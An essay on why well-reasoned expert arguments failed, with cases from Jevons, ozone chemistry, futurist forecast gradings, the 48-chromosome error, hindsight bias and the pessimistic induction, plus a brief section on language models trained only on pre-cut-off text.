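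Fermi once put the chance of nuclear weapons at 10 percent. Yudkowsky, correcting one of his earlier essays, concedes that this estimate may have been justifiable. Every path to a bomb, including the one through plutonium, may have depended on the small amount of uranium-235 that survives on Earth, in which case nuclear weapons were almost impossible. Yudkowsky still cannot see why Fermi chose 10 percent rather than 2 or 50.

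Readers who replied to Yudkowsky suggested a more recent case. Theorists had good reason to believe that a crystal one atom thick would be unstable, yet in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a single layer of carbon. One reader says the theory was correct for crystals of essentially infinite size but did not apply to finite ones. Another says a free sheet does roll up, but the pessimists forgot that someone could lay it on a backing. The readers disagree about which assumption failed, but both describe a result that was correct for the case the theorists analysed but not for the one that mattered in practice.

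### Coal and metals

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons reported that British coal consumption was growing by 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, annual consumption would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to about 2.6 billion tons in 1961, and Britain would burn about 103 billion tons in the 110 years from 1861. The best geological estimate put the coal within 4,000 feet of the surface at about 83 billion tons. Jevons concluded that growth had to stop because coal would come from ever deeper and more expensive seams, not because the mines would empty, and that Britain would lose its industrial lead to countries with cheaper coal.

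Jevons anticipated the obvious replies. He argued that better engines would not save coal, because they would make steam power cheaper and people would use more of it. He also considered other sources of energy, including petroleum, and judged that none could take coal's place.

British coal output did peak, in 1913 at about 287 million tons, and Britain did lose its industrial lead. But the country kept getting richer while burning less coal, because oil, gas and later nuclear power replaced much of it. Jevons had treated the link between coal and prosperity as permanent. A reader who checked only his compound growth calculations or the geologists' figures would have found no error.

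The biologist Paul Ehrlich similarly argued that a growing population would use up the limited supply of raw materials and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon replied that higher prices lead people to find new deposits, use less, or switch to other materials. In 1980 the two bet on the prices of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ehrlich and two colleagues notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the $1,000 bundle cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less they would pay him. World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the bundle's price fell by more than half after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

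The result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) ran the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 in *Luck or Skill?* and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Simon also benefited from a recession in the early 1980s and the 1985 collapse of an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin. Ehrlich had underrated how far supply responds to price, but for Simon to win in 1990, supply also had to respond within ten years, and in many decades it did not.

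### Arguments that held

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The argument has three links:

- CFCs are so unreactive that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere.
- Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
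- A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then gives it up to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Scientists could check each step of the argument without waiting for the ozone to disappear. James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. Chemists could measure in a laboratory how the gases absorb ultraviolet light and how fast chlorine reacts with ozone. Within a few years, instruments on balloons had shown that CFCs thin out with height in the stratosphere, as Molina and Rowland expected. They had also detected chlorine monoxide (ClO), which forms as an intermediate product when chlorine destroys ozone.

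Estimates of the amount of damage were much less reliable. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7 percent in 1976, about 16 percent in 1979 and only 2 to 4 percent in 1984. In 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent. The models had included only reactions between gases. But in the polar winter, reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns.

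The ozone argument left out a process, just as the Castle Bravo calculation did, but its conclusion survived because the missing process happened to add to the damage. The conclusion was also easier to support. To show that CFCs destroy ozone, Molina and Rowland needed three links to hold and nothing else to cancel the effect. Predicting how much ozone would be lost, or how large an explosion would be, requires a complete list of the processes that matter, and testing the known ones separately does not show that the list is complete. Claims of impossibility have the same weakness. Rutherford would have had to exclude every route to atomic power, since Szilard needed only one to show that it was possible.

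Sometimes a scientist can allow for an unmeasured process by assuming the worst about it. During the Second World War, physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument against this in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Nobody had measured the relevant reactions, so they assumed reaction rates far higher than they thought likely, and found that the hot air would still lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it. They asked for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. None of the hundreds of later nuclear explosions in the atmosphere set off a runaway reaction in the air. The designers of the Castle Bravo device also faced a reaction they did not understand well, but they used their best estimate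 instead of a worst case, and it put the reaction's contribution at almost nothing.

These errors did not all run in one direction:

| Argument | What its author assumed | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo yield | Lithium-7 is almost inert | Understated a danger |
| Newcomb on flight | Engines and wings are near their limit | Understated what was possible |
| Rutherford on atomic power | Each reaction needs its own particle from a beam | Understated what was possible, including a weapon |
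| Jevons on coal | Nothing can replace coal | Overstated a danger |
| Ehrlich on metals | Supply cannot keep up with demand | Overstated a danger, for that decade |
| Ozone estimate of 1984 | Only reactions between gases matter | Understated a danger |

Someone who suspects that an argument rests on a false assumption needs to know which assumption is false to tell whether the conclusion is too alarming or too reassuring.

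### Famous errors and graded forecasts

Six cases can show how arguments fail but not how often, because people are more likely to retell an expert's error than a correct argument. Suppose 1,000 experts argue that something cannot be done and 100 of them are wrong. If later writers retell 30 of the errors and 9 of the 900 correct arguments, then 77 percent of the arguments readers hear about are wrong, compared with 10 percent of all the arguments made. Physicists' correct dismissals of perpetual-motion machines, for example, are rarely retold. Successful ideas are also retold more often than failed ones. Szilard's idea is famous because it worked, while most speculative patents from 1934 are little known.

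Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on selected examples. Writers cite forecasts that now look prescient to show that it is feasible, or famous failures to show that it is hopeless. A better approach is to choose a set of old forecasts by a rule unrelated to how they turned out, and then grade all of them.

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the whole list. Each expert separately rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. A 2 meant a good forecast that had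 come true, and a 3 meant that it might still come true. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent passed. Cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business scored among the best, and human hibernation among the worst.

The pass mark was strict in that a forecast failed if six judges gave it a 2 and two gave it a 3, for an average of 2.25. The judges also differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had happened, partly because the book worded some of them loosely (for example, "new techniques for keeping physically fit").

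Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, while no other field did better than about 50 percent. Albright attributes this to the fact that computing equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and the trend continued. He advises forecasters to look for such trends today. The advice is sensible, but the grading does not test it, because the results cannot show that someone in 1967 could have told which trends would last.

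Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts on their first list of 100. The sentence is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser argues that they meant it as a prediction. For a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range includes odds of five to one in favor, or a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the first 100 were even more likely. Only 45 percent of those forecasts were correct, so Kahn and Wiener were very overconfident.

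Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports a larger exercise, which Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research carried out at his request. He wanted forecasters who hadn't been selected for being right, so he chose the three best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb ignored their fiction, searched 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction, and scored every prediction it found about technology or its effects. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). The results below cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5. The hit rates leave out ambiguous cases.

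| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Counting the ambiguous cases as misses lowers the overall rates to 35, 40 and 28 percent. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

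Karnofsky finds Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones about what would not happen, such as that nobody would have invented time travel. Karnofsky concludes that the three together were mediocre but not clueless.

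Karnofsky admits that no benchmark separates a good hit rate from a bad one, and that other people could read the same results differently. He also had a stake in the answer, because critics had used futurists' poor reputation against his own claims about AI. The difficulty ratings also depend on the judge. In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. Arb first rated this prediction as difficult but later lowered the rating to 3, and Karnofsky disagrees with the change.

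Predictions may also be less accurate the further ahead they look. Karnofsky cites gradings of the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. About half of those for 2009 were graded true and half false, but among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. The two sets contained different predictions, so the later ones may have been bolder.

Muehlhauser's 2019 review is more pessimistic about what anyone can learn from such exercises. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 can easily be checked against the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check, because the forecasters didn't say how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a 50 percent hit rate could reflect good judgement or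 overconfidence. Usually nobody had recorded what an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time, or what a simple extrapolation would have given. Muehlhauser found that the people who produced or paid for even the best-known studies had never checked their forecasts, which suggests that the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

The gradings are also limited as evidence about arguments. Kahn and Wiener's list contains only predictions that something would happen, so every miss is an innovation that failed to arrive, and inventions they never thought of don't count against them. Grading such a list can show that they were too optimistic about technology, but it can't reveal a mistake like Newcomb's. Most of the graded forecasts are also bare statements. Karnofsky notes that the three novelists gave little or no reasoning, so their hit rate of 45 percent is very little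 evidence of how often a careful argument with stated premises turns out to be wrong.

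## Why people inside a period miss its assumptions

Nearly everyone in a period may share a false assumption because nobody has thought of the alternative. No physicist of the 1860s could have named nuclear fusion as the Sun's source of energy, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. Sometimes one person thinks of the alternative, as Perry did, and the rest dismiss or ignore it. In other cases people state the assumption at first and later forget that it is one. Kelvin said in 1862 that he was setting aside chemical heat, but anyone who repeated only his figure left out that qualification.

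These situations call for different remedies. A patient reader can find a forgotten assumption in the original papers and a dismissed alternative in a critic's work, but reading will not turn up an idea that nobody has had.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

Human cells normally contain 46 chromosomes, but for more than 30 years biologists believed they contained 48. The American zoologist Theophilus Painter did most to establish that figure in the early 1920s, working from slides on which the chromosomes lay in clumps. In a 1921 note he reported counts ranging from 45 to 48 and said his clearest cells showed only 46. He later settled on 48, and other biologists repeated the number without mentioning his earlier uncertainty.

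In 1952 T. C. Hsu found that a weak salt solution spreads the chromosomes apart. He could see them far better than Painter had, yet he still reported 48. Three years later, in Lund, Sweden, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan shortened Hsu's treatment to a minute or two and added colchicine, a drug that makes dividing cells accumulate at the stage when chromosomes are easiest to count. *The Chromosome Number of Man* (Tjio and Levan, 1956) reported 46 chromosomes in all but four of 265 dividing cells from the lung tissue of four embryos.

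Better technique was only part of the reason the accepted human chromosome count changed from 48 to 46. Tjio and Levan mention that three other researchers had repeatedly counted 46 in embryonic liver cells the previous spring, but had suspended their work because they could not find all 48. Tjio and Levan also re-examined a photograph that Hsu had published and thought that it, like many older photographs, fitted 46 better than 48. Levan had recently analysed a cultured cell with 48 chromosomes and had "naturally" taken that for the normal number. Harper (2006), in *The discovery of the human chromosome number in Lund, 1955–1956*, likewise attributes the long error both to the need for technical advances before a reliable count was possible and to the power of accepted conclusions.

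The liver researchers faced the choice Duhem described. Either the accepted count of 48 chromosomes was wrong or their slides were, and they blamed the slides. They had some reason to, since damaged cells lose chromosomes, and Tjio and Levan themselves disregarded low counts from cells that looked damaged. The right answer didn't take any imagination, since 46 is as easy to think of as 48.

### Questions that nobody asks

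The philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that every question presupposes something. A doctor who asks what caused a fever presupposes that something did. Many presuppositions are answers to earlier questions, so people can check them. Collingwood thought that others, which he called absolute presuppositions, answer no question. The belief that every event has a cause is an example, because a researcher who fails to find a cause concludes that it is still hidden. He held that absolute presuppositions are neither true nor false, and that people tend to get annoyed when asked to justify one.

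Collingwood's account explains why some questions never come up, but it fits few of the failures described so far. People could test the claims that heat crosses the Earth's interior only by conduction and that human cells have 48 chromosomes. These were ordinary factual claims, and both were false.

Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician and microbiologist, came closer to such cases in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935), a study of how researchers developed a blood test for syphilis. He argued that people who regularly exchange ideas acquire a "thought style", a trained readiness to perceive some things and not others. A beginner at the microscope sees a blur. Training teaches the beginner to recognise particular forms at once, but makes it harder to see anything that doesn't match them. Fleck also described how people protect an established system of ideas from correction.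 Contradicting it seems unthinkable to them, and they overlook observations that don't fit. When they do notice one, they keep quiet about it or work hard to explain it away. The chromosome count followed this pattern closely, from the misread photographs to the suspended liver study.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for a scientific achievement that shows a field which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Most research, which he called normal science, extends the paradigm without questioning it. Scientists tend to set aside questions the paradigm gives them no way to answer, treating them as metaphysics or as another field's concern.

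Kuhn thought this narrowness was useful because a scientist who knows exactly what to expect can tell when something has gone wrong. Tjio and Levan were surprised to count 46 human chromosomes only because they expected 48. But the liver researchers also expected 48, and that led them to stop their study. Scientists with a precise expectation can notice a discrepancy without knowing which assumption caused it.

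### Causes missing from a list

Collingwood, Fleck and Kuhn all argued from historical cases they had chosen themselves. Psychologists have studied a small version of the problem by experiment. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used diagrams that sort the possible causes of a car failing to start into branches. The full diagram had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a category for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell into each category.

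Some participants saw a diagram with three of the six branches removed. The instructions told them that the branches shown probably did not cover everything. If they had allowed for the missing branches, their estimate for "all other problems" would have risen by the amount that people with the full diagram gave to those branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the averages:

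| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches removed | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the shortened diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely.

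With the same branches missing, the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "other", while the students moved only 16 percent. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but these figures suggest a bigger difference. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

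The cause of the effect is also open to question. According to *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a recent replication of a related experiment, supports the idea that people's answers depend on how the list divides the possibilities, but finds that this dependence varies more with context than expected. Equal shares cannot fully explain the students' answers. With four categories, an equal share is 25 percent, so students who started there and moved too little towards 47 or 61 would have ended above 25, but the averages were 14 and 23.

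Every student presumably knew that cars have batteries, so the experiment shows people failing to allow for causes they already knew about. A cause that nobody has discovered should be even harder to allow for. Slovic and colleagues think people are often too certain because they do not realise that their knowledge rests on shaky assumptions. In another experiment, 30 percent of participants gave odds above 50 to 1 to the false claim that homicides are more common than suicides. They may have assumed, without noticing, that whatever comes to mind easily must be common.

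### Why past assumptions look obvious now

A modern reader who wonders how anyone in the Kelvin dispute could have missed convection may be misjudging how the evidence looked at the time, as Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) suggests.

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told some students nothing about the result and told the others that one of the four outcomes had happened, which was untrue for most of them. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. Those told nothing put the probability of a British victory at 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, which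 gave 24 such comparisons. In all of them, the average estimate for an outcome was higher among students told it had happened, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told that the British won rated this sentence's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students told that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. In the same way, Perry's remark about cobbler's wax stands out to a reader who knows that the mantle flows, although in 1895 it was one consideration among many.

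Learning how something turned out can be a good reason to revise one's view of how predictable it was, so Fischhoff ran a second experiment in which students who had read an outcome had to answer as if they had not. They still overestimated what they would have known. Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. One of the failures reports no statistically significant difference, which is weak evidence against an effect unless the sample was large.

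Hindsight bias makes past thinkers look careless. Someone who believes that earlier errors were easy to spot may expect to spot today's errors just as easily. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that "a seemingly surprise-free past" could lead people into a future full of surprises.

### Training, deference and funding

Biologists learned as students that humans have 48 chromosomes, found the same number in the work of people they respected, and had little reason to doubt it. No funding body or referee ordered them to find that number. Deferring to earlier work is usually sensible because nobody can recheck everything, but it means that a hundred researchers who agree may all be relying on a single early count.

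The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that science has become worse at producing fundamentally new theories. Others had suggested that today's larger, better-connected scientific communities should be better than earlier ones at finding alternatives to accepted theories. Stanford replies that three historical changes worked the other way:

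- In the mid-nineteenth century, science became a profession. Gentlemen with private incomes could pursue ideas that their colleagues thought silly, but a salaried scientist depends on colleagues' opinions.
- After the Second World War, governments began to fund academic research through grants for specific projects. A scientist now has to persuade a panel trained in the existing theory before starting work.
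- Projects grew larger and more hierarchical, so junior researchers spend longer working on their seniors' ideas.

He supports the last point with figures from the US National Institutes of Health. The median age at which a researcher with a PhD first led a project on the agency's main grants rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received over half of the agency's competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17 percent in 2003. He also cites an experiment on refereeing in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above invented studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. Finally, he reports that in Kevin Zollman's idealised models of scientific communities, faster communication brings quicker agreement but a greater risk of agreeing on the wrong view.

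This is good evidence that scientists have reasons to be cautious, but weaker evidence that they think of fewer alternatives, because none of it measures how many they consider. Young researchers' share of grants may have fallen partly because training takes longer or because older scientists retire later. Stanford concedes that it is hard to weigh his three changes against improvements such as a more diverse membership, and he relies heavily on the complaints of scientists and funding officials. He also accepts that funding more unorthodox work would mean funding more failures. The earlier system had weaknesses too, since Perry's criticism was neglected even though there were no grant panels at the time.

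Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, separates forces inside research from outside pressures such as funding. The miscount of human chromosomes seems to have come mostly from inside research. Some researchers had already counted 46 but didn't believe their result, and reforming grants would not have helped them.

### Old books and outsiders

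In his 1944 introduction to a translation of *On the Incarnation*, by the fourth-century bishop Athanasius, the literary scholar C. S. Lewis observed that both sides in old controversies usually took for granted things that a modern reader would reject. He inferred that opponents in modern controversies do the same. As a corrective, he advised people to read at least one old book for every three new ones, because he thought earlier writers made as many mistakes as modern ones, but different ones.

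Lewis based his advice to read old books on his own experience as a reader and offered no test of it. The advice ought to work when an assumption is newer than the book. For example, a biologist in 1940 who looked up Painter's 1921 note would have found that the human chromosome count of 48 had once been doubtful. Old books cannot help when their writers made the same assumption, and nobody in 1890 could have learned about nuclear fusion from an older book.

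Outsiders are another possible source of help. Stanford reports that Kuhn thought fundamental change depends on young scientists and newcomers to a field. Levan was a newcomer who had begun his career breeding sugar beets and clover, according to the Science History Institute's magazine, Distillations. Colchicine was also a familiar tool in plant research. But Hsu, who had trained on fruit flies, was a newcomer too, and he reported 48 human chromosomes.

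Kelvin's case is a reason not to trust outsiders too far, since he came to geology from physics and brought a false assumption of his own. People also retell outsiders' successes more often than their misunderstandings. Still, an outsider's objection is worth checking even when their conclusion deserves little trust. Comparing disciplines can also help, since the conflict between physics and geology showed that something was wrong long before anyone knew what.

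### Language models with a cut-off date

Researchers can now train a language model, a program that learns to continue text, only on writing from before a certain date, and compare its output with what people have learned since. This is roughly the reverse of reading books from the future, which Lewis could not do.

The largest of these models described so far is talkie, which *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented in April. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its makers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model about half that size, trained on 54 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models of Polish from before 1918, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from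 1913 to 1946.

Talkie, a language model with no knowledge of events after 1930, tends to give answers that reflect the outlook of its sources. When users ask about the future, it calls a second world war doubtful and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Yet plenty of people in 1930 feared another war, so the model's default answer may reflect the common opinion in its sources and not the best thinking they contain.

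The answers may not represent 1930. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* points out that the language model talkie mixes ideas from the whole nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. When asked to name the current US president, it sometimes gives Herbert Hoover, but it once named James Buchanan and predicted that Abraham Lincoln would succeed him, which would make the year about 1860.

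A harder test, proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (project report, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Success would suggest that the older writings already contained what the new theory needed. Researchers would first have to rule out leaks, such as a modern preface in the scan of an old book. They would also have to avoid giving hints, because they know, as a physicist in 1911 did not, that Newton's account of gravity is the assumption to question. Failure would show little, because the supply of old text is limited and the resulting models reason poorly by current standards.

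Much of the published testing checks something more basic, whether the models' information really stops at their cut-offs. Luo and colleagues built a set of 2,344 historical events to check that their model has information about its own period and not about later ones. A model should also predict text from after its cut-off less accurately, but later text may be harder to predict in general, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, notes that researchers need to compare the drop in accuracy with that of a control model. These checks are necessary, but they do not yet show that such a model can help anyone see past the assumptions of its period, let alone those of our own.

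### Were the assumptions visible to someone?

One objection is that attributing errors to a period's blindness excuses people too easily. Painter had seen 46 chromosomes in his clearest cells, the liver researchers had repeatedly counted 46, and Perry had explained what was wrong with Kelvin's model. On this view, the alternatives were usually available, and people failed to take them seriously.

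The objection is right about many cases, though not about the Sun. But almost every assumption has doubters, so knowing that someone doubted an assumption is little help in finding the false one. Suppose an argument rests on 40 assumptions, only one of them is false, and critics have attacked 30 of them, including the false one. Learning that critics have attacked a particular assumption raises the chance that it is false only from 1 in 40 to 1 in 30. Later readers miss this difficulty because they remember the attack on the false assumption and forget the attacks on the other 29.

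Philosophers have had a similar argument about blame. Critics of Stanford insist that historical context explains why scientists failed to think of their successors' theories. *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* (2022) proposes considering scientists' professional obligations instead. By that standard, the liver researchers did nothing wrong in doubting their own slides, but they might have published the count and let others try to explain it.

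Looking at how defenders of the assumption replied to criticism does help. Even a reader in 1895 who knew no geology could have noticed that Kelvin, in his reply to Perry, hardly addressed the possibility that the Earth's interior flows.

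## What past errors say about present beliefs

Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age and the count of 48 human chromosomes were well supported by the standards of their day, but both were wrong. Errors like these are the basis for an argument that much of what scientists believe now must also be wrong. Leo Tolstoy made a version of it in 1893, when he argued that unless his own century was an exception, later generations would regard some of its science as his contemporaries regarded medieval scholasticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the argument from Tolstoy to the present. Modern versions are directed against scientific realists, who hold that our successful theories are probably true, at least approximately.

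### The pessimistic induction

The pessimistic induction is the inference that because many successful past theories proved false, present ones probably will too. The best-known version comes from a 1981 paper by the philosopher Larry Laudan. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, sets out the general argument in three steps:

1. Past theories that were successful typically turned out to be false.
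2. So our present theories, although successful, will probably turn out to be false.
3. Therefore we should not believe our best present theories.

A theory is successful in this sense if its predictions fit what people observe. Laudan listed about a dozen theories that he said had been successful and that scientists later abandoned. They included the theories that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston, that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that light travels as waves in an ether that fills all space. Augustin Fresnel's version of the ether theory made the striking prediction that a small round disc should have a bright spot in the middle of its shadow, and experimenters later found one.

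Laudan claimed that for every highly successful past theory about things we still think exist, one could find half a dozen about things we no longer think exist. He never counted them, and it's hard to see how anyone could, because people disagree about where one theory ends and the next begins.

Fahrbach's *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* separates a strong version of the argument, on which most present theories are false, from a weak version, on which a significant fraction are. If 100 scientific fields have one accepted theory each, and every field has replaced its theory three times, then 300 of the 400 successful theories so far were false. If only 33 fields have replaced theirs, and only once, then 33 of 133 were false, or about 25 percent. Fahrbach thinks even the weak version would refute realism, since nobody knows which present theories are false.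 That conclusion seems too hasty, because if a quarter of our theories are false and we can't tell which, each one still has a 75 percent chance of being true, and that is a reason for moderate confidence.

### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford offered a second induction, which is about scientists' failures of imagination. An unconceived alternative is a serious rival explanation that fits the evidence but that nobody has yet thought of. In Magnus's summary, the argument runs:

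1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their favourite successful theories.
2. So present scientists fail to conceive of alternatives to theirs.
3. Therefore we should not believe our best present theories insofar as scientists reached them by eliminating rivals.

Reasoning by elimination sometimes works well. Magnus gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth did it, because nobody else could have got in. Stanford thinks scientists can't be nearly as sure that they have considered every possible explanation when they study the constitution of matter, the remote past or the workings of the cell.

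Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century research on heredity. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises them. Charles Darwin thought that a parent's features directly cause the similar features of its offspring. He never considered that both might have a common cause in hereditary material passed down the generations, which is roughly what biologists believe now. August Weismann did not think of a process that would leave a full copy of an organism's hereditary information in each specialised cell. Francis Galton missed the possibility that the effect of one hereditary unit depends on the others. Stanford argues that these were serious alternatives because later biologists came to accept them.

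### When true theories are rare

In 2001 the philosopher Peter Lewis objected that a long list of false theories that succeeded does not show that success is a poor sign of truth. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 100 are true. All the true ones succeed, and so do 5 percent of the false ones. Then 145 theories succeed, and 100 of them, or 69 percent, are true, even though a historian could compile a long list from the 45 that are false.

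Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 are true:

| True theories among 1,000 | Successful and true | Successful but false | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | about 50 | 17% |

In both rows, every true theory succeeds and 95 percent of the false ones fail, so success is an equally good test in each. The results differ only because true theories are rarer in the second row. Doctors meet the same problem when they screen for a rare disease and most of the positive results are false.

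So Laudan's list can't discredit success as a test of truth. But Lewis's objection gives us no reason to trust present theories either. If Laudan's ratio of six to one were accurate, only 1 successful theory in 7, or 14 percent, would be true. The test in the table would give that result if about 8 theories in 1,000 were true. If true theories are still that rare, and false ones still pass as easily, a successful theory today also has only a 14 percent chance of being true.

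To be more confident than that, a realist has to show that something has changed. Scientists may now propose true theories more often because they build on earlier discoveries, or false theories may now be less likely to succeed. The second change would matter a great deal. If 10 in 1,000 theories are true, cutting the share of false theories that succeed from 5 percent to 0.5 percent raises the share of successful theories that are true from 17 to 67 percent.

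Nobody knows what proportion of proposed theories are true. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that this is a problem for both optimists and pessimists about science. Optimists say that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not true, and pessimists point to the failures, but both arguments need a base rate that neither side can supply. Magnus recommends "retail" arguments about particular kinds of claim over "wholesale" arguments about science as a whole.

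### Which past theories to count

Fahrbach replies to the pessimists that their examples are too old. The number of scientific articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If it doubles every 22 years, the total 88 years ago was a sixteenth of what it is now. Fahrbach estimates from this growth that scientists have done at least 95 percent of all scientific work since 1915 and at least 80 percent since 1950. They had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list before 1915, during the first 5 percent of the work. If theories have been much more stable during the other 95 percent, the list is a poor guide to what will happen next.

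I would give this argument some weight but not as much as Fahrbach does.

The growth of science is a reason to trust a current theory only where the additional work has tested that theory in new ways. An article that takes a theory for granted does not test it. Biologists published a great deal between the early 1920s and 1956, but nearly all of that work left the false count of human chromosomes uncorrected. Recent theories have also had less time to be proved wrong.

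Moti Mizrahi tried to avoid hand-picked examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he collected 124 theories from various sources, drew 40 at random, and found that scientists now accept about 72 percent, have abandoned 15 percent and are still debating 12 percent. Random sampling is better than choosing famous failures, but accepted theories can still be false, and a similar sample from 1890 would have counted the ether among the accepted ones.

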